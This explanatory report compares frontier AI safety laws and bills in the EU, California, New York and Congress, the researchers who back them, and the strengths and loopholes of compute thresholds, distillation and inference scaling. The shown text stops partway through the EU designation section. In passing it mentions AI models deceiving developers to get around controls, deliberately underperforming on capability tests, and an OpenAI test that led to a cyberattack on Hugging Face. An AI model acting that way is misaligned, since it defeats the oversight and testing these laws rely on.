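# Laws for frontier AI backed by leading researchers, and how their safety obligations differ

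## What the proposals are and which researchers back them

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California, New York and the European Union have adopted such laws since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed stricter ones. Some of AI's best-known researchers have publicly backed such laws, including Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Hinton won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook.

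The proposals that leading researchers back all target frontier AI but otherwise have little in common. They range from requiring a company to publish a plan for handling dangerous models to banning everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. They also differ in which companies they cover, what a developer must do before and after release, who checks the work, who can stop a model, and what the penalties are for a breach.

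### Frontier models and the harms in view

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the latest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. Each is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on its weights. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines weights as numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's neurons.

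To train a model, the developer feeds the network an enormous body of text, has it predict each next fragment, and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer, or solutions to programming and mathematics problems that a computer can check. Engineers don't program the resulting abilities by hand, so they find out what a model can do mostly by testing it once it exists. They can miss things, which is why so many of the proposals focus on tests.

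Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Most US bills define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would take 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to reach that total. A company that trains a frontier model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer.

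Developers often put a new model to internal use, such as writing code or helping with research on its successor, before anyone outside the company sees it. Deployment means making the model available to people outside the company. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, while others publish the weights for anyone to download. Once weights are published or stolen, the developer cannot recall the copies.

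According to CSIS, every US state bill in its comparison covers harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from cyberattacks, and from serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also cover loss of control over the model.

One fear is that a model could coach a novice through building a weapon. An expert group that advised California's governor reported in June 2025 that evidence of such risks from novices had grown, in a passage that Sen. Scott Wiener's office reproduced in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. Cyber risk became a practical concern in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its model Mythos, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

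Until July 2026, loss of control had the weakest record of actual cases. That month, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) describes how the episode pushed lawmakers of both parties toward legislation. Some drafters also worry about models that mislead the people testing them. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists a model deceiving its developer to get around controls as an incident, alongside stolen weights.

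In recent US bills, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident of a listed kind will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot falls outside that definition. The European Union's regime covers a wider range of risks, which CSIS says include large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm.

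### From Brussels and Sacramento to Congress

Bengio and Russell asked Congress for AI rules as early as July 2023, when they testified before a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The EU legislated first. Its 2024 AI Act states the duties of general-purpose model developers in broad terms, and a code of practice spells out how a company can meet them. The European Commission had independent experts draft the code and put Bengio in charge of the working group on technical measures against the gravest risks. His work on the code is the only support from these researchers that involved drafting the text itself.

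California State Senator Scott Wiener wrote two bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their largest models for dangerous abilities and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice instead. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which draws on the group's report and mainly requires developers to publish safety plans. Newsom signed it. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's three leaders.

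New York's RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 and Massachusetts S. 2630 resemble SB 53 in structure. California's SB 813 instead relies on private assessors, now called independent verification organizations, to judge how well developers manage risk. CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law.

Congress moved more slowly. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to override state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank,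 attributes her decision to news of what Mythos could do.

The result, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was released as a discussion draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version of the draft's frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors and a referral to two House committees.

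Members of the House and Senate had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has a bill called the AI Risk Management and Security Act. Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

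Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill to lawmakers. After Politico published it in October, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Two more bills followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a release. The House's SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

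| Proposal | Sponsor | Date and status | Who is on record for it | Form of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | European Union | Act adopted June 2024; code published July 2025 | Bengio | Drafting role in the code |
| California SB 1047 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Introduced February 2024; Newsom vetoed it September 2024 | Bengio, Hinton, Russell; the law professor Lawrence Lessig | Signed letter, August 2024 |
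| California SB 53 | Sen. Scott Wiener | Newsom signed it September 2025 | Russell, Clark Barrett, Jessica Newman | Statements in the sponsor's press release |
| New York RAISE Act | Assemblymember Alex Bores, Sen. Andrew Gounardes | Passed June 2025; Gov. Kathy Hochul signed it December 2025 | Hinton, Bengio | General statements, according to press coverage |
| California SB 813 | Sen. Jerry McNerney | Law since 2026 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig, Gillian Hadfield and 16 others | Signed letter, April 2025, on an earlier version |
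| S. 2938 | Sens. Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Introduced September 2025; not enacted | Bengio and Russell, on AI rules in general | Testimony to the two senators, July 2023 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit | October 2025; a public statement, not a bill | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Signatures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Illinois legislators | Approved by June 2026 | – | – |
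| Massachusetts S. 2630 | Massachusetts legislators | Under discussion in June 2026 | – | – |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Discussion draft, June 2026 | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Introduced 23 July 2026; in committee; Trahan has since revised it | Policy institutes and analysts | Published comments on the July version |
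| AI Risk Management and Security Act | Sen. Mark Warner | Proposed | – | – |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Bernie Sanders, Rep. Greg Casar | Announced 3 September 2026 | Sponsors | Press release |
| Anthropic's draft | None in Congress | Politico published it 16 October 2026 | Anthropic | Circulated to lawmakers |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Outline 19 November 2026; discussion draft 2 December | Sponsors | Press release |
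| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Announced 3 December 2026 | Sponsor | Press release |

A dash is weak evidence about a researcher's position. Researchers can support a bill in an interview or advise its drafters without signing a letter, and the newest texts are only days old.

### What the researchers put their names to

The fullest statement of the researchers' case is still the one they made for SB 1047. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, sent to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers on 7 August 2024, called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" and listed what it lacked. The bill had no licensing regime, so companies would not need an agency's permission to train or deploy a model, and they would assess their own risks. They also would not be strictly liable for a catastrophe, that is, liable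 even without fault.

That list reassures a nervous governor that the bill is mild, but it also shows what a stronger law could add. Schiff has now proposed licensing, which SB 1047 left out.

The four conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, and claimed only that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to justify safety testing and common-sense precautions. They thought some catastrophic risks might emerge within years rather than decades. They told investors who dismissed the risks as science fiction that a company that believes this should not mind being accountable for them. They also said that industry and government had made aircraft and medicines safe through deliberate effort, and cited Boeing as an example of what can happen when regulators let a company police itself.

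Bengio and colleagues also argued that the bill would not drive startups out of California. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which only the largest startups could afford. It applied to every developer doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Large developers had already voluntarily promised many of the same measures. Bengio and colleagues added that basic safety checks would strengthen public confidence in AI, and they particularly praised the bill's protection of whistleblowers.

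They oversimplified when they described SB 1047 as less restrictive than similar rules in Europe and China. The bill was narrower than the EU regime, which reaches more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. But its shutdown requirement was harsher, and CSIS notes that it went well beyond anything negotiators considered for the EU AI Act.

Researchers of equal standing opposed the bill. TIME named Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the vocal opponents, and Andrew Ng argued for regulating applications of AI instead of the underlying models.

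Eight months later, in April 2025, all four signers of the SB 1047 letter endorsed a very different bill, SB 813. The letter supporting it, in Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025), has 21 signatures. As the bill then stood, California's attorney general would have accredited private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would have gained certain legal protections.

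In 2024 the four wrote that society could not simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments. They later backed a scheme that its supporters advertised as entirely voluntary. The two positions are compatible if one thinks outside standards with a reward attached are better than promises that companies write for themselves, but the scheme falls far short of a legal duty to test.

This second letter has limits as evidence of researchers' support. Fathom, the nonprofit that published it, had developed the idea behind the bill and supported its introduction. The signers said they might disagree about what AI policy should be, and agreed only that SB 813 was the "most responsive, well-designed model yet." They endorsed the 2025 draft, which changed before it became law. LaCasse describes a final version in which a state agency designates the verification organizations, and does not mention the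 attorney general accrediting them.

Russell also supported SB 53. In September 2025 he urged Newsom to sign it, and repeated a line from the 2024 letter about AI companies facing fewer rules than sandwich shops. Clark Barrett, who co-directs the Stanford Center for AI Safety, called the bill "a positive step." Jessica Newman of Berkeley, speaking for herself, valued the public information it would produce. Sen. Scott Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. So Russell was recommending a law much weaker than what he had called the bare minimum a year earlier, which suggests he settled for what Newsom might sign.

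A month later Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions hold. In under fifteen months, Russell had supported mandatory testing, voluntary private standards, published safety plans and a ban. He seems to want a good deal of regulation and to accept it in stages, though opponents could call his positions inconsistent. The signers of the 2024 letter likewise called SB 1047 a "first step." A prominent researcher's support for a bill is therefore good evidence that they prefer it to current law, but not that they think it is enough.

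Public praise for the federal bills of 2026 has come from a different group of supporters. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects endorsements of the July FRONTIER Act from policy institutes, advocacy groups and analysts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" but also said it had flaws. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted assurance that state laws would stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

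Support for the FRONTIER Act overlaps somewhat with support for the SB 813 letter. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the bill's use of independent verifiers, as did Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had signed the letter in 2025. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, one of the bill's sponsors, calls it imperfect and "only the first step" in *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. By December, Hashim and colleagues ranked the SAFE AI Act above it.

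*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, quotes only the three sponsors in support of the SAFE AI Act. Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and safety leaders. Hinton has a looser connection to Sanders. LaCasse reported that Hinton and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute would feature in a closed-door briefing that Sanders planned for colleagues in September. Agreeing to brief senators on a danger does not amount to endorsing a bill, although Hinton's signature on the superintelligence statement suggests he sympathizes with the aim.

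### Congress after the November 2026 elections

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by the time of the elections. The most promising Senate talks, between Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz (R-Texas) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota), had stalled by late September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the session after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

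Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and sponsors must reintroduce them to continue. Trahan and Schiff will then be in the majority. House Democrats have also discussed a select committee on AI with subpoena power. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu lead that effort, and LaCasse expects resistance from Democrats on committees that already oversee AI.

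Republican votes will still matter, because a bill needs either President Trump's signature or two thirds of each chamber. Only one of the three leading bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, though Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace state AI laws, but Hashim and colleagues say none of the three bills would displace stronger state laws.

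## Training compute as the test of who is covered

Every frontier AI law needs a rule for deciding which models or companies must comply. Most of the proposals start from training compute. A developer has duties if training its model took more than a set number of operations, and usually has none otherwise. This test is attractive because a company can work out the number before it trains anything, but compute only roughly predicts the dangerous abilities that lawmakers care about.

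### Counting the operations

The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the network's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more.

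At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with 10^12 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations. This is just above the 10^26 threshold in most US bills and twelve times the European Union's threshold of 10^25. Training a smaller model with 10^11 parameters on 10^13 tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. But if the larger model generated some of those tokens, the smaller model may have picked up much of its ability.

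Many companies keep their parameter and token counts secret, but training compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 a week. Multiplying the weekly figure by the number of chips and weeks gives an upper limit, because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. A cloud company can do this calculation from its own records without seeing the model.

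Both methods leave open what belongs in the total. Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the laws of the time did not specify whether to count all the "experts" in a network that uses only a few of them for each token. The laws also did not cover products that chain several models together. Heim and Koessler agree that no standard method exists, but they think the details matter little while the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. Their argument is fair for a model far above the threshold, but less convincing for one that a company has deliberately sized to finish just below it.

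### Where the laws draw the line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into US policy in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later bills kept the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) compares the order with the EU AI Act and California's vetoed SB 1047. Rep. Lori Trahan's office has published the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

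| Text | Line | Does later fine-tuning count? | Other conditions | Who can move the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Unclear | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Probably yes | The developer can rebut the presumption | European Commission |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Only if the starting model was already above the line | Training cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
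| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Yes | Company revenue and spending, for many duties | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upward only |

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations mainly shifts the burden of proof, whereas the 10^26 threshold in the US bills determines whether a model is covered. A model above 10^25 is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can then argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data.

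To be covered by SB 1047, a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations of training compute and $100 million in training cost, calculated at average cloud prices. Heim and Koessler, using what they call an optimistic rental price, put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024. On that estimate, a model could exceed the compute threshold and still not be covered. They also cite a finding that the amount of computing a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the compute needed to reach $100 million would have risen from about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 to nearly 3 × 10^26 two years later, without any amendment to the bill.

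The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller and more specialized set of data. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for good answers. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act would cover the resulting model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 apparently would not have covered it, on Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, because the starting model was below the threshold.

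Heim and Koessler would have left this later training out because in 2024 it typically added about 1% to a model's compute, and because the many outside firms that fine-tune the same model would each have to count again. The first reason is now weaker. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing reinforcement learning as a new focus of scaling in 2024. A rule that counted only the first stage of training would now miss a growing share of the compute.

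### The dispute over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the links between the two are imprecise. More compute tends to reduce a model's errors in predicting text, fewer errors tend to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. They still defend compute as an easy first way to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look.

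The best argument for using training compute is that developers can estimate it before training starts. A company has to budget for a run that will occupy tens of thousands of chips, so it knows roughly how many operations it will use. A government can therefore require it to secure its computers before there are any weights to steal. Tests of ability can't be run until there is a model. They are also easier to game, because a developer can choose easy tests or a model might deliberately do badly on them. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally makes the model worse.

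The compute threshold also exempts small firms. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, more than most startups and university laboratories can spend. As chips get cheaper, the threshold will exempt fewer of them.

Because training compute is a crude filter, they would attach only modest duties to it. A developer that crossed the threshold would have to notify the government, test the model, assess its risks, and perhaps take a few precautions that it could drop if the tests went well. Any further duties would depend on the test results. They compare this to the EU's rules for online platforms, under which having 45 million monthly users triggers a risk assessment but doesn't imply that a platform is harmful.

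Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She noted that small models were catching up with large ones. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion.

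These comparisons are better evidence about model size than about training compute. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model trained on far more text can use as much as a large one. But Hooker also credits cleaner data, better training methods and the use of large models as teachers, all of which can improve a model's abilities without a matching increase in compute.

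Her complaint about the numbers themselves is harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers can predict fairly well how compute reduces a model's text-prediction errors, but particular abilities often emerge irregularly, and the predictions are frequently based on fewer than 100 models. For example, one protein model had already used six times the 10^23 threshold for biology without seeming notably more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid that threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

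Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, which is to filter which models get tested. This answers the objection for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers lose only the cost of some tests. It doesn't answer it for dangerous models below the threshold, because no one has to test them. The filter's value therefore depends on how often models below the threshold turn out to be dangerous.

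The two sides are closer on remedies. Hooker would rank models each year on several measures, including tests for specific risks, and examine the top 5 to 10%. Heim and Koessler would combine compute with tests of a model's abilities once it exists. Hooker's ranking adapts better to change, but a company could not know before training where its model would rank, so the ranking would not provide the early warning that makes compute useful.

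### How many models cross the lines

When Hooker wrote, no known model had crossed 10^26, and she worried that the thresholds would have no practical effect. The research institute Epoch AI later listed 33 models released or announced by mid-2025 that it estimated at 10^25 or more, and 22 others that it could not rule out. Only two of its numerical estimates exceed 10^26: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and, much more speculatively, 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

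Epoch AI estimated training compute from parameter counts, data and hardware where it could find them. For some other models, it used scores on standard tests. When it checked this second method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, so if the true figure were 2.2 times that, the model would be above the US legal threshold. A regulator would need the company's own records to be sure.

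More recent figures are all forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 in its central scenario, about 10 in its low one and 80 in its high one. By 2030 the central figure is 235, with a range of 61 to 528. The researchers projected the compute of the largest training run from hardware spending, chip prices and the length of runs. They then assumed that other models' compute would be spread out below the largest roughly as it had been since 2010, with adjustments for how many companies stay near the frontier.

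*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. To get these counts, it projects how much compute developers will devote to training and how they will divide it among larger and smaller models. Both forecasts assume that past patterns of investment continue in some form, and the spread of Epoch AI's scenarios shows how much the results depend on that assumption.

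Regulators' workload may grow more slowly than these totals, because one company often trains several models. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers. If a law requires one safety plan from each company, regulators have far fewer plans to check than there are models.

Tying the threshold to the largest training run to date could keep the number of newly covered models steady. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of the largest run would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. But the threshold would rise quickly. In February 2025 it would have been 4.6 × 10^25 operations, a tenth of Grok-3's training compute. If the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, the trend Epoch AI extrapolates, the threshold would be close to 10^27 by February 2027. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would then be exempt, however dangerous it was, because another developer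 had trained a larger one.

### When the same ability takes less compute

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed compute threshold can miss models as capable as those it once covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

If the compute needed for a given ability halved every eight months, it would halve three times in two years. An ability that once took 10^26 operations would then take 10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25. Less than three months later, the compute needed would fall below the EU's line too.

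A halving time of eight months is plausible. Ord estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year, through better algorithms and cheaper hardware together. Chips' computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, which accounts for a factor of about 1.4 a year. That leaves a factor of roughly 2.9 for algorithms, enough to halve the compute needed about every eight months. Both inputs rest on work from 2023 and 2024, and the pace may well have changed since.

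More models will thus cross the 10^26 threshold each year, while some that stay below it will match earlier models that had to cross it. Heim and Koessler argue that lowering the threshold would keep a given ability covered but bring in smaller and poorer developers, while raising it would exempt those developers but leave the ability uncovered. They add that the right threshold need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, because defenders can also use AI and a society that has had time to prepare may be able to tolerate abilities that once alarmed it.

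The EU can raise or lower its compute threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, the Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years but could only raise it. That limit fits poorly with the review's criteria, under which the official must choose the level that best captures models posing a catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. If those algorithms made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official could publish that finding but would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. The limit protects small developers from an agency that keeps widening its reach, but it also makes the law slow to respond to improving algorithms, the trend most likely to weaken it.

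Pistillo and Villalobos describe a different solution from a May 2024 draft of SB 1047. The draft would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This test would have tracked ability as algorithms improved, but developers would have had to predict test results before training, which is much harder than predicting compute. The legislature replaced it with the fixed compute threshold and the training cost threshold.

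### Models that learn from other models

The smaller model in the worked example took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, partly because it was distilled from a larger one. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers produced by a large "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a student can need as little as about a tenth of its teacher's compute. Their examples include Orca, which a team of six trained on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

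They also describe a more deliberate way to avoid coverage. A company could train a teacher model above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell only the student model trained on its outputs. The FRONTIER Act partly blocks this, because anyone who has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer, whether or not they sell the model. But the student would probably not be a frontier model itself, because the bill counts only the compute used for a model's original training run and later changes to it, and a student trained from scratch is not a changed version of its teacher. A separate company that trained a student on the outputs of a rival's model would have no obligations under the bill.

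The EU's rule may reach further. An explanatory note to its AI Act counts computing used for "synthetic data generation", although Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that the Act does not address this kind of reuse. A model uses about two operations per parameter to write one token, so the 10^12-parameter teacher uses about 2 × 10^12 per token. If the teacher wrote a fifth of the student's 10^13 tokens, that would add 4 × 10^24 operations and bring the student's total to 10^25, the Act's threshold. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the EU can also classify a student by its performance on tests.

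Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. The first would cover every student model whose teacher was above the compute threshold. The second would lower the threshold tenfold for student models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student model in the worked example would be covered in both places under the first rule, but only in the EU under the second.

The first rule covers more cases, but they would include any startup or university group that trained a student model on a frontier model's answers, even one with far less money and staff than a frontier company. Heim and Koessler's argument that a compute threshold spares small firms would no longer hold. The student model's developer may also not know how much compute went into someone else's teacher model.

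Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, to avoid burdening the thousands of people who adapt existing models. They based the figure on published data on how a model's errors fall as compute increases. Those data imply that a 14.4% increase in compute cuts errors by about 2%, the smallest improvement they could confidently distinguish from noise. The FRONTIER Act has no such minimum. Its rule is simpler and leaves no gap below 15%, but every developer near the compute threshold has to keep a running total.

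### Heavy computing at the time of use

Inference is the computing a model does when someone uses it. A developer can have a model reason at length before it answers, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. This improves the answers without adding to training compute, and none of the four texts in the table counts inference compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute, and that in mathematics and programming, 100,000 to a million times more inference can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would then perform like one trained with 10^(24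 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26, operations, which Ord rounds up to 10^27.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected that improvements after the main training run would not let a model skip several generations. By early 2025, Ord thought OpenAI's deep research tool might already outperform a system trained with 10^26 operations, despite having been trained with fewer. Hooker's earlier warning that inference could change a model's risk was more accurate than Heim and Koessler's expectation.

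With many methods, more inference eventually brings little further benefit, though Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Cost is another limit, since more inference makes every answer more expensive. That matters a good deal for a product with millions of users, but much less for an attacker who needs one working cyberattack and can pay for a very long search. This limit is also easing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

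Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses about 10^11 per request. If its developer raised that to 10^14, the extra would count as a hundredfold increase in training compute, and the law would treat it as a 10^26 model. But Ord points out that whether the law covers a model would then depend on how people use it. The same weights could go from exempt to covered because a customer paid for longer reasoning, and a developer that publishes its weights would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

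Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Coverage would still depend on something the developer did before release. Ord concedes that this rule is more complicated and loses some of the clarity that made a compute threshold attractive. It would also cover many more companies, because leading models are now routinely trained to reason at length and the lower threshold would usually apply. Pistillo and Villalobos counted nearly 40 organizations with models above 10^24 at the end of 2024.

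*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly agree that training compute is a useful first screen but not a sufficient basis for a system of rules. It argues for monitoring and enforcing limits on inference as well, and says that the engineers designing tools to verify inference and the policy writers proposing duties for it have mostly ignored each other's work.

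## Capabilities and company size as the test of who is covered

Instead of compute, a law can use a model's capabilities or its developer's size to decide who is covered. Capability tests track danger most closely, but they take time and their results depend on who runs them. Company size is easy to establish from the accounts but only loosely related to danger. The EU AI Act includes a form of capability test. American laws and bills mostly use company size alongside the 10^26 compute threshold.

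### Writing a dangerous ability into law

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, shown by testing, at which duties begin or tighten. To write one into law, someone has to name the ability, choose a test for it, set the score that meets the threshold, and decide who runs the test and when.

Evaluators cannot directly test, for example, whether a model can help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Instead, they ask one group of volunteers to plan the work with the model's help and another to plan it with only the internet, and experts grade the plans. Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the system card, the company's published account of its testing, the internet group scored about 25% on average and the group with the model scored about 63%, roughly 2.5 times as much. Anthropic could not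 tell whether the model had crossed its own threshold, so it applied stricter protections as a precaution.

A company can settle its doubts that way. A statute would have to state in advance whether 2.5 times is too much, and a developer that disagreed could go to court.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain what a pass mark should be based on. They contrast capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which state directly how much added risk is too much. Suppose a government will accept one extra successful attack per thousand years and expects ten serious attempts a year. A model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 10 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could not detect a change that small.

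For that reason, they recommend that companies decide on an acceptable level of risk, use it to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Their advice concerns companies that already test their models. A law that used capabilities to decide who is covered would have a further problem, because someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. Such a law would either have to make every developer test, and so cover them all, or risk missing a dangerous model that no one had tested. The American texts avoid this problem by using compute to decide coverage. They then require the larger developers to set their own capability thresholds in their safety plans.

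### The European Commission's power to designate

A model falls under the EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations qualify, and the Commission can designate smaller ones, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

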